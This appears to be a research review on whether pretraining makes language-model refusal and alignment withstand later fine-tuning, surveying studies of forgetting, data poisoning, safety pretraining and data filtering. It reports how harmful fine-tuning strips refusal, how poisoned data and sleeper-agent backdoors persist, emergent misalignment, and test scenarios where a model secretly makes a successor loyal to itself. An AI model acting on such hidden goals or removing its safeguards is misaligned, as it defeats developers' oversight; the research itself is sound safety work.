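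Two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), had an unusual training schedule. Their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and reduced it only near the end. Sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the reduction began. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This suggests that the number of tokens alone did not cause the fragility, since it would then have built up throughout pretraining.

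Rofin and colleagues say their evidence is correlational and does not prove that the falling learning rate causes the sharpness. Springer and colleagues' small models also complicate the explanation, because those with longer pretraining were more sensitive even though all of them finished with a learning rate of zero. The time a model spends at low learning rates may matter, or the amount of pretraining text may have its own effect.

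Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the idea by intervening. For small changes to the weights, they use the approximation

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

where curvature is the sharpness in the direction of the move. The formula separates the counterpart of brain maintenance, a shorter distance, from that of cognitive reserve, a lower curvature.

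To lower the curvature, they used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Before each update, SAM shifts the weights a short way in the direction that most raises the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. It then calculates the adjustment needed there and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where nearby weights also work well. They pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, with and without SAM, then fine-tuned them on computer code until both kinds had learned it equally well. Loss on pretraining text rose by 0.5 in the ordinary models and by only 0.1 in the SAM models. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. It also remained when both kinds of model had started with the same loss, so SAM was not simply holding models back at an earlier and safer stage. Using higher learning rates and spending less time lowering them at the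 end of pretraining also helped.

SAM can help even when it is used for only a small part of training. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it with SAM on another 50 billion. It then lost 31% less general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after quantization to four bits, than a model trained with the usual recipe.

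This comes close to reserve in the strict sense. SAM models also lost less to random noise of the same size. Like the bilingual model of Daras and colleagues, they performed similarly or slightly worse before any damage. But the protection came from the training algorithm rather than richer text, and it again applied to abilities. A model can be flat with respect to ordinary text and still have fragile refusal. Guo and colleagues found that refusal is sensitive mostly to changes in a few directions, and pretraining with SAM cannot flatten the response of a behaviour the model has not yet learned.

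### Larger models forget less

The evidence is more favourable for larger models, at least for retaining abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes much forgetting to limited capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a small model trained on a very large amount of text has little spare capacity and must overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

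Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens (about 17,000 per weight) and then taught it Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by losing English. A model of the same kind trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish with hardly any loss of English, as long as a penalty kept its predictions on earlier text from changing. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, but the penalty made a bigger difference than size did.

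Tokens per weight may also explain why Springer and colleagues found the decline in one OLMo model and not in the other. Training on 3 trillion tokens amounts to about 3,000 tokens per weight for a model with 1 billion weights, but only about 430 for a model with 7 billion. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had nearly 1,900 per weight. So a larger model may still be fragile in this way if its developer also trains it on more text. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, since Rofin and colleagues found that a lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces forgetting even when a model learns the new data equally well.

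Experiments that increase pretraining text and model size together cannot separate their effects. For instance, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) predicts forgetting from model size and the amount of fine-tuning data, but every model was pretrained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on more text.

The most encouraging results are older and come mainly from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained networks on about 14 million labelled pictures. They then trained each network to tell apart five kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, and then five others, such as frogs and ships. While learning the second set, a network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first,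 while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting, and the researchers found no case where it made forgetting worse.

Higher accuracy on the first task doesn't explain why pretrained networks forget less either. They still forgot less when their training on that task was stopped early, so that they were no more accurate than networks without pretraining. Among networks without pretraining, size made no clear difference to forgetting, so extra weights seem to help only if pretraining has put them to use. In larger pretrained networks, the internal patterns for different kinds of object also overlapped less, so a new task would disturb them less.

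This design is closer to the case of refusal than the language-model studies are, because the network learned the behaviour at risk after pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues saw similar effects in a preliminary experiment with language models, but this design tests image classification, which is very different from refusing a request.

### Larger models and harmful data

The results differ for harmful fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples. Most were passages from books, and up to 2% showed compliance with harmful requests. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, each fine-tuned model's replies to 50 harmful requests, and the researchers subtracted the model's score from before fine-tuning.

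Larger models learned more harmful behaviour from the same data. After five passes through the data, the score rose by an extra 0.063 for each unit of the logarithm of model size, with a standard error of 0.020. If these are natural logarithms, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more. A similar test with politically biased articles showed a smaller but significant effect. In a third test, with code that became insecure in a particular year, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

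An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), had mixed results on model size. In one experiment, 100 corrupted examples made a model with 3 billion weights misjudge more than twice as many texts as one with 770 million. But as Bowen and colleagues point out, a second experiment found the largest model, with 11 billion weights, less susceptible than the others.

One family in the larger study, Gemma-2, also showed the opposite trend. Its larger models learned less harmful behaviour than its smaller ones, possibly because the smallest was unusually vulnerable. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's results after ten harmful examples cannot settle the question, because those examples removed most of the refusal in every model.

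The way researchers measure harm may exaggerate the effect of size. The score that Bowen and colleagues used reflects how specific and convincing a harmful reply is, as well as whether the model refuses. A refusal scores zero in any model, but when models stop refusing, the more capable ones write more convincing answers. Some of the extra harm measured in larger models may therefore reflect greater competence rather than a greater loss of refusal. Measurements of small models are also less consistent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a test of refusal and a test of harmfulness agreed better as models got larger.

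Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for their main result. Larger models may learn anything faster from a given number of examples, or safety training specifically may be easier to remove from them. To distinguish between these, they propose testing whether larger models learn harmful behaviour faster by a greater margin than they learn harmless behaviour. If the margin is the same for both, we can learn little from the result about how well refusal in larger models withstands fine-tuning.

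### Which behaviour is at stake

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different behaviours under different kinds of later training.

| Behaviour at risk | Later change | Effect of longer pretraining | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities from pretraining | Noise or training on another subject | More loss, once a small model has seen a great deal of text | Less loss |
| An image task learned after pretraining | Another image task | Less loss | Less loss |
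| Safe answers learned after pretraining | Training on unsafe answers | Faster loss in one small model | Faster loss in most comparisons |

In the first two rows, the new training does not require the model to give up the old behaviour, so a model with spare capacity can learn the new task and keep that behaviour. In the third row it cannot do both, because learning to comply with harmful requests means no longer refusing them. Anything that speeds up learning then also speeds up the loss of refusal. A larger model's refusal could therefore be better protected against accidental damage, yet an attacker could still remove it sooner.

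Bowen and colleagues cite related earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a certain cue appears. In that work, safety training removed the behaviour less effectively from larger models. If later training seldom includes the cue, it contradicts the hidden behaviour less directly than training on harmful examples contradicts refusal. Larger size might then help both wanted and unwanted behaviours last.

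Benign fine-tuning falls between these cases. A set of mathematics problems does not ask a model to comply with harmful requests, which suggests that a larger model should keep its refusal better, as the image classifiers kept their first task. But every example shows the model answering, so the training also opposes refusal to some degree. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also argue that general forgetting does not fully explain the loss of refusal. A model could keep nearly all its knowledge and still lose the few internal directions that refusal depends on.

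The disagreement about longer pretraining is harder to resolve. Ramasesh and colleagues found, in experiments on images, that it protected a later-learned task. Ji and colleagues found that it made later-learned safety easier to reverse with training that directly opposed the behaviour. Springer and colleagues found that it made abilities more fragile, but these were abilities the models had before post-training. A fairer test would take snapshots from one pretraining run with a constant learning rate, post-train each one, and then add random noise to its weights. Models learn nothing from random noise, so fast learners would not be at a disadvantage.

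## Does any rich text help, or only text about safety?

Pretraining can also be richer because its text is better or more varied, even if the amount of text stays the same. In the closest test of this, Lu and colleagues gave six copies of one small model equal amounts of different kinds of text at the end of pretraining, then put all six through the same post-training.

### Six copies of one model

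The copies started from OLMo-2-1B, which has about 1 billion weights, after its first 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each copy then trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what had come before, from one of these sources:

- *Web text* from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages.
- *Filtered web text* from DCLM, a collection that uses a different quality filter.
- *Normative prose*, such as descriptions of how AI models should behave and surveys of people's values.
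- *Safety text*, which contains harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.
- *Mathematics* from web pages.
- *Synthetic educational text*, which a language model had written.

All six copies had the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal. They then had the same preference training, which used 60,000 pairs of answers and was aimed at helpfulness, not safety. Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training with three random seeds.

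Before preference training, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. None of the other copies differed significantly from the safety copy. With only three runs per copy, this is a weak check, and a joint test of all six copies does find a borderline difference (F = 3.3, p ≈ 0.04). But the safety copy started slightly below the web copy, so a higher starting refusal rate cannot explain its later results.

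The table gives refusal erosion during preference training, in percentage points. It includes a seventh model that skipped the extra 500 million tokens.

| Test set | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety copy's refusal rate still fell a lot, to about 64%, but the drop was about a quarter smaller than the web copy's, which ended at about 57%.

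The same difference appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Both copies learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. On a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points.

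A shorter round of preference training, on votes by users of a public chatbot site, did less damage. The web copy lost 9.1 points and the safety copy lost 6.8, again about a quarter less. If safety text made each unit of training less harmful, the gap in points between the copies should grow with the damage, as it did here. Cognitive reserve researchers look for this pattern, called moderation, in people, but the two rounds also used different data.

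### Which kinds of text protected refusal

Filtered web text and mathematics gave no more protection than the web text did. Normative prose helped slightly on two test sets and hurt on the third. It contained more stock refusal phrases than the safety text did, so the copy trained on safety text probably did not keep refusing just because it had seen more of those phrases. The safety text stood out for its harmful scenarios and its criticism of bad answers, though word counts alone can't show that these made the difference.

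Synthetic educational text is the most interesting case for a theory of general reserve because it was not about safety. It gave strong protection on XSTest-unsafe, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. After preference training, the overall refusal rate of the copy trained on this text did not differ significantly from that of the safety copy (p = 0.59), while the other four copies refused significantly less often than the safety copy. One possible reason is that explanations written by a language model resemble the answers an assistant learns to give in post-training. The result could also be due to chance, because Lu and colleagues trained only one copy on each kind of text and repeated only the post-training.

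Rich text in general may also help somewhat, since web text reduced average erosion by 5.6 points compared with no extra text. On AdvBench, web text accounted for most of the improvement, and the safety text added only 3.3 points. On XSTest-unsafe, where harmful requests are worded much like harmless ones, nearly all the improvement required safety text.

The 5.6-point benefit could come from the quality of the web text or from training on 500 million more tokens. Lu and colleagues call the text generic, but it comes from FineWeb-Edu, whose pages a classifier selected for educational value. They would have needed a copy trained on unfiltered pages to separate the two explanations.

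The experiment also did not test variety directly, because each copy's extra text came from a single collection. The web text probably covered the widest range of subjects, but it protected refusal less well than the safety text, which was narrow and so scarce that the copy trained on it went through its 219 million tokens more than twice.

### Whether safety text has to come last

Lu and colleagues also trained two copies on 500 million tokens each of filtered web text and safety text, in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, preference training lowered refusal by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest-unsafe. When the safety text came first, refusal fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, which was no better overall than with web text alone.

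This is hard to reconcile with the idea of reserve as a lasting benefit of early experience. Schooling seems to raise people's cognitive abilities for decades. The protection from the safety text was more like the effect of recent practice, since 500 million tokens of ordinary text were enough to remove it.

### How much safety text it takes

The protection also shrank when the same 500 million tokens followed a longer pretraining.

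| Tokens before the extra text | Extra text as a share of earlier training | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure differs slightly from the 8.2 points in the main comparison because it includes test requests that overlap with the safety text. The second has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, which makes it too uncertain to distinguish from zero. At the 49-billion-token starting point, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none.

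Lu and colleagues conclude that the share of safety text matters. If so, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach a 1% share, more than 180 times as much as they had.

But the longer-trained model also lost less of its refusal, so there was less loss to prevent. The web copy that branched off after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining still refused 85% of harmful requests on average at the end of preference training, compared with 57% for the copy that branched off at 49 billion. Even if the later copy had refused every request beforehand, it lost at most 15 points, less than half as much as the earlier copy. Preventing a quarter of that loss would save less than 4 points.

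Those figures are also weak evidence that longer pretraining protects refusal from harmless updates, though the experiment was not designed to test this, and larger margins before preference training could produce the same result. Ji and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models on unsafe answers.

### What the safety copy kept

The safety copy kept mostly a general readiness to refuse requests, whether or not they were harmful. In a separate round of testing, its refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web copy's on harmless requests that look harmful, and 3.1 to 13.2 points less on four sets of harmful requests. When a classifier rated the content of the answers, the two copies differed at most weakly in how harmful their answers were. The erosion figures therefore overstate how much the safety text would help a developer who wants a model to refuse the right requests.

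This side effect may be avoidable. When Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, a model from another family, safety text reduced erosion from 25.3 points to 10.5, and the two copies refused harmless requests equally often. The copies were less closely matched before preference training, however, with refusal rates of 84.3% for the web copy and 79.6% for the safety copy.

In the main experiment, the safety copy also scored 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability, and this gap existed before preference training. On one of them, MMLU, both copies scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Results from models this weak may not apply to how a capable assistant loses refusal.

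Lu and colleagues found no sign of a benefit for honesty. They tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, but the ranking of the copies changed with the scoring method. The later training was only harmless training, so the results do not cover harmful fine-tuning, pruning or random noise.

Whether the safety copy has reserve in the strict sense depends on its margins, which Lu and colleagues did not measure. The ceiling on refusal rates does not explain the result, because the proportional saving is similar on the probit scale, where the average refusal rate fell by 1.07 for the web copy and 0.82 for the safety copy. But safety text could have spread the margins more widely without changing the initial refusal rate, giving the copy an advantage at the start that the rate does not show. The counterpart of brain maintenance, in which the safety copy's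 weights would have changed less, is less likely because preference training moved both copies' weights equally far.

### Better and broader text in other experiments

No published experiment appears to have varied only the breadth of pretraining text, kept its amount fixed, and then measured how well refusal or honesty survived. The nearest evidence on text quality is about ordinary abilities. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) pretrained small models on web text and, partway through, began mixing in one of five other kinds of text. They then fine-tuned all the models the same way and measured their loss on ordinary web text (lower loss means better prediction).

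For models with 1 billion weights fine-tuned on school mathematics, the loss was 3.134 after pretraining on plain web text, 3.137 with higher-quality web pages mixed in, and 3.018 with mathematics mixed in instead. After fine-tuning on Python code, the model pretrained with higher-quality pages did slightly worse than the one pretrained on plain web text alone. Higher-quality text did not help in general, but text similar to the fine-tuning data sometimes did. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* likewise found that mixing post-training examples into pretraining helped models retain them.

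Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a model that already knows some mathematics starts closer to the fine-tuning data, so it has less to learn and the fine-tuning disturbs it less. That would be brain maintenance rather than cognitive reserve. Their measure also favours the plain model, which was trained most on the kind of web text used in the test, so it could have missed a small benefit from better text.

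Filtering unsafe material out of pretraining text can weaken safety. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights, gave them all the same safety training, and then fine-tuned them on mathematics. The attack success rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on the full collection of text and 43.8% for one pretrained only on the text that classifiers had rated safest. Adding text that explained harms and showed refusals lowered the rate to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The filtered collection may also have been less varied, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing unsafe text from the effect of reducing variety. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out discussion of AI added little to the benefit of text showing AI systems behaving well, and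 even less after post-training.

Toxic text in pretraining can also make post-training more effective. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum full of abuse. With 10% of the text from 4chan, the pretrained model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But after preference training it fell to 27, compared with 39 for the model pretrained only on clean text. The models with more 4chan text had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which may have made it easier to suppress. The experiment measured how well the models learned a safety behaviour, but did not test whether that behaviour lasted through later fine-tuning.

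Older studies disagree about variety. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) trained several language models on up to 15 tasks in a row. RoBERTa-base (125 million weights) forgot less than BERT-large (336 million), which the researchers attribute to RoBERTa's more diverse pretraining text. But RoBERTa was also trained on about ten times as much text and with a different method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

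Controlled experiments on image classifiers suggest that the amount of pretraining data matters more than its variety. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained classifiers, fine-tuned them to recognise wild animals, and tested them on photographs from unfamiliar cameras. Classifiers pretrained on more images were more robust. With the total held at 60,000 images, using four times as many categories, with a quarter as many images in each, made no difference. However, these experiments tested robustness to new inputs rather than to changes in the weights.

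Poor text may harm safety more than rich text protects it. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues trained finished models on about 1.2 million tokens of social-media posts and then repeated some instruction tuning. Llama-3-8B's risk score on AdvBench (higher is less safe) was 61 without the posts, 68 after long, unpopular ones and 89 after short, popular ones. When they sorted the posts by content quality, good and bad posts both gave a score of 84, though a second safety test showed a difference. Length affected safety much more than popularity did, so the damage may have come partly from learning to write tersely.

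Little evidence therefore suggests that general enrichment protects refusal. The best evidence is the partial protection from synthetic educational text, which came from a single copy, and the small benefit of extra web text, which may have nothing to do with quality. An extra 1% of text could hardly reproduce the effect of a lifelong education, so a model trained on richer text throughout pretraining might still do better. But any such benefit would have to come from something other than the quality filtering developers already use, since neither Lu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues found that a better web filter helped.

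## Does safety learned during pretraining last longer than safety added afterwards?

Developers usually leave safety to post-training, after a model has read nearly all of its training text. Several research groups have instead put safety material into pretraining, most of them using far more than the 500 million tokens that Lu and colleagues added at the end. Nearly all of these models then also went through ordinary post-training. The experiments therefore mostly compare models taught safety twice with models taught it once, rather than models given equal amounts of safety training at different times.

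### Rewriting the harmful part of the web

Maini and colleagues scored their pretraining text for harmfulness, from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote passages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the dangers or the history involved. For example, a bare web page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows. Passages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and gives reasons. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles about ethics, which they call moral education. The rewritten text alone came to about 100 billion tokens.

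Straight after pretraining, a model with 1.7 billion weights and no safety material in its pretraining data complied with 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for a model trained on all the safety material. Instruction tuning that included refusals then brought the attack success rate close to zero in both. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised it again, to 38.8% in the model pretrained without safety material and 8.4% in the other.

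After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time against the model pretrained only on the safest text. Adding the rewritten passages to pretraining lowered this rate to 33.6%, adding the refusal dialogues as well brought it to 25.1%, and including moral education too brought it to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues' figures show that the rewritten passages, which mostly explain harm and do not demonstrate refusals, produced the largest drop and moral education the smallest, although they credit moral education with the largest gain.

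The remaining drop, to 8.4%, involves a warning tag that the researchers inserted at random points in harmful passages during pretraining, so that the model learned to predict the tag near such content. A search method called SafeBeam can then use these predictions as the model writes, by keeping several candidate continuations and discarding the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. Some of the tag's benefit may therefore depend on using SafeBeam.

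Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only during instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tag was in pretraining. However, the two models probably differed in more than the timing of the tag. The 8% matches the result for the full recipe, which also included the rewritten text and refusals, while the model with the late tag had standard pretraining.

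It is hard to tell whether any of this is reserve, because near-zero attack success before fine-tuning can hide large differences in margin. As a rough check, if every response that isn't harmful counts as a refusal, the gap between the two models on the probit scale was 1.08 after pretraining and 1.09 after the mathematics training. A constant gap is what we would expect if the safety-pretrained model started with more margin and both models then lost the same amount. The match may be partly luck, since the first test gave the models unfinished harmful text to continue and the second used ordinary requests. Still, these results can be explained without assuming that the safety-pretrained model lost less margin than the other one.

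### When to introduce the material

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same safety material and model size but varied when the material first appeared. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the safety material from the start, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%. The last two trained only on text rated safe until the material was introduced, and a fourth model trained only on such text throughout.

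With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.

The result for models fine-tuned on mathematics is less clear than the abstract suggests. In the abstract, Sam and colleagues favour starting at 20% to 60% and describe the benefit as clearest after harmless fine-tuning. However, they recommend 0% or 20% for ordinary sampling in the caption of the figure showing the fine-tuned models, and roughly 20% in the main text. Only 20% appears in all three places. Yet *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* cites the study as evidence that these interventions work better the earlier they begin.

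The design also doesn't separate timing from quantity, because models that start earlier see more safety material. A model that starts 20% of the way through pretraining trains for another 480 billion tokens with safety material in the mixture, while one that starts at 60% does so for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the models with the most safety material were not consistently the safest, so quantity can't explain everything. That is fair, but having less material could still partly cancel a benefit from starting later. The five repetitions behind the main results also seem to vary only the sampling of answers, not the pretraining run, so chance differences between runs could account for small gaps between start times.

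Introducing safety material early did not visibly reduce the model's ability. The model trained with it from the beginning averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 35.6% for the model that started 60% of the way through pretraining.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can benefit from safety training, and that very early safety training may teach only shallow rules. Their measurements of internal activity do not directly test this. Probes distinguished safe from harmful text best in models trained on the safety material from the start, especially with the warning tag, but those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling. Fine-tuned models can also recognise harm and comply anyway, so a clearer representation of harm does not necessarily make refusal more durable.

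### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contains science fiction, news and essays about artificial intelligence, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether such text teaches a model how an AI is supposed to behave. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts well. Another model had the same amount of text about AIs that act badly.

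Each question in the test puts the model in one of 4,174 situations and offers it two actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action.

After pretraining, the ordinary model picked the unsafe answer 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given the good examples and 51% for the model given the bad ones. The good examples also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, so the model had learned more than a list of answers.

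All the models then had the same instruction tuning and preference training. The ordinary model's rate fell to 34.9%, while the rate for the model with good examples rose to 13.2%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 22 but was still large. One reason it remained may be that the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and rarely covered deception or power-seeking. The gap might be smaller if post-training targeted these problems.

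The researchers also varied when the good examples appeared.

| Good examples | Amount | Misaligned choices after pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Last 9% of pretraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| An extra final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Late examples had the strongest immediate effect, but post-training then removed more of that effect. The model that had seen good examples throughout changed least. It had also seen 11 times as many good examples, so its stability may come from quantity rather than an early start. Its final advantage over the last model in the table was also not reliable. When the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, both models picked the misaligned action about 9% of the time.

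The effect of bad examples also depended on when they appeared. Models trained on them only late in pretraining were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training, with rates of about 45% compared with 34.9%. When the examples appeared throughout pretraining, post-training brought the rate down to 26.9%. The researchers think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress, as in the experiment with toxic posts from 4chan.

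The type of good example also mattered. The researchers rewrote public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to add a kind AI companion. These stories helped much less than short documents about the specific dilemmas in the test. This is more consistent with rehearsal than with a broad moral education.

Two further experiments tested what happens after post-training. One was the fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code, which showed no elasticity. The model with good examples kept its advantage, but the ordinary model lost nothing either, so there was no damage that reserve could have reduced.

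The other experiment did cause damage, by fine-tuning the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Training on such a narrow set of bad answers can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. This happened to all of the main models. Good examples in pretraining had improved the models' behaviour, but no kind of pretraining consistently reduced emergent misalignment.

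These results come from one pretraining run per condition, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. Some of the questions are about deception and sycophancy, so the study tests honesty more directly than the work on refusal does. But choosing an honest action from two options is easier than being honest in a long conversation, and the main results combine these questions with others about power and self-preservation.

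### How early exposure could make learning last

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* gives the clearest account of why early training might last, although it does not study safety. It examines the effect of mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining. In the basic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on texts about music until it stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens about chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they included in pretraining, from none to a full pass.

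Early exposure made almost no difference to how well the model predicted music texts right after post-training. But after the chemistry training, models with more early exposure predicted them better. As in the refusal experiment by Lu and colleagues, the benefit appeared only after something damaged what the model had learned.

In that experiment, models that saw music early also saw more of it in total. A second version fixed the total at a single pass, so any text used in pretraining was unavailable for post-training. As the researchers moved more music into pretraining, the model did worse right after post-training but better after the chemistry training. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes. However, they also describe retention as improving consistently with each shift towards pretraining, so retention alone would favour moving all the data there. A split makes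 sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after someone else fine-tunes the model.

The researchers found similar benefits when general instructions replaced either the music or the chemistry data, when the model learned instructions before music, and in a model with 1 billion weights. Mixing a little web text into post-training helped further, at least in the small models, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

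Their explanation uses a network of two layers that learns separate features of its data. Some features matter to every task. Others, the specialised features, matter only for music. In the simplest case, a feature's contribution to the output is

contribution = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × input

where *w*₁ is its weight in the first layer and *w*₂ its weight in the second. Training changes *w*₁ by an amount proportional to *w*₂, and *w*₂ by an amount proportional to *w*₁. If both are zero, neither can grow. A feature that pretraining never started to build therefore stays missing in post-training, however useful it would be.

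Mixing a small share of music data into pretraining can be enough for the network to start learning a specialised music feature. If the feature has strength β in the music data and music makes up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength during pretraining is α × β. Suppose the network learns only features stronger than 0.5 in the time available. It learns a feature of strength 60 when music is 1% of the text, because 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. With no music, the feature's effective strength is zero and the network never learns it.

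A model without specialised features can get better at music only by changing features it shares with other tasks, and later training on chemistry reverses those changes. If a model has specialised features, it can store part of what it learns about music in them. Chemistry texts do not activate these features, so training on chemistry does not change them.

In the terms used for the brain, this is closer to maintenance than to cognitive reserve, because the damage mostly misses the weights that matter for music rather than the model tolerating damage to them. The same reasoning suggests that harmful fine-tuning could still change any specialised features for refusal, since examples of compliance with harmful requests would activate them. Random noise would also affect these features, along with everything else in the model.

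Applying this to refusal is speculative. The experiments covered music, chemistry and general instructions, and measured how well models predicted text, not how they responded to harmful requests. The theory also assumes that some weights are exactly zero, whereas a real network's weights rarely are, and post-training might slowly build the missing feature. Harmless fine-tuning may also change refusal features, since it often disturbs the internal directions that refusal depends on.

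### Lacking knowledge and declining to use it

The most durable protection from pretraining so far comes from leaving text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents using a list of key terms, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

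On multiple-choice questions about this kind of biology, where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a model with a milder filter scored 33.9%. The filter barely lowered general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, from 45.7% to 44.7%. When the questions gave no answer options, filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on dangerous-biology papers. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material.

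Here, a safeguard built into pretraining lasted much longer than one added afterwards. But it is not a safety behaviour like refusal or honesty. These models had no instruction tuning, and nobody tested whether they refused anything. Reserve would mean keeping an ability despite damage, whereas here the attacker is trying to add an ability, which is slow because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

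Putting the missing information in the prompt can show whether a model lacks knowledge or declines to use it. A model that only lacks the knowledge can now answer, while one that reliably refuses still won't. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and paired each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the passage, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

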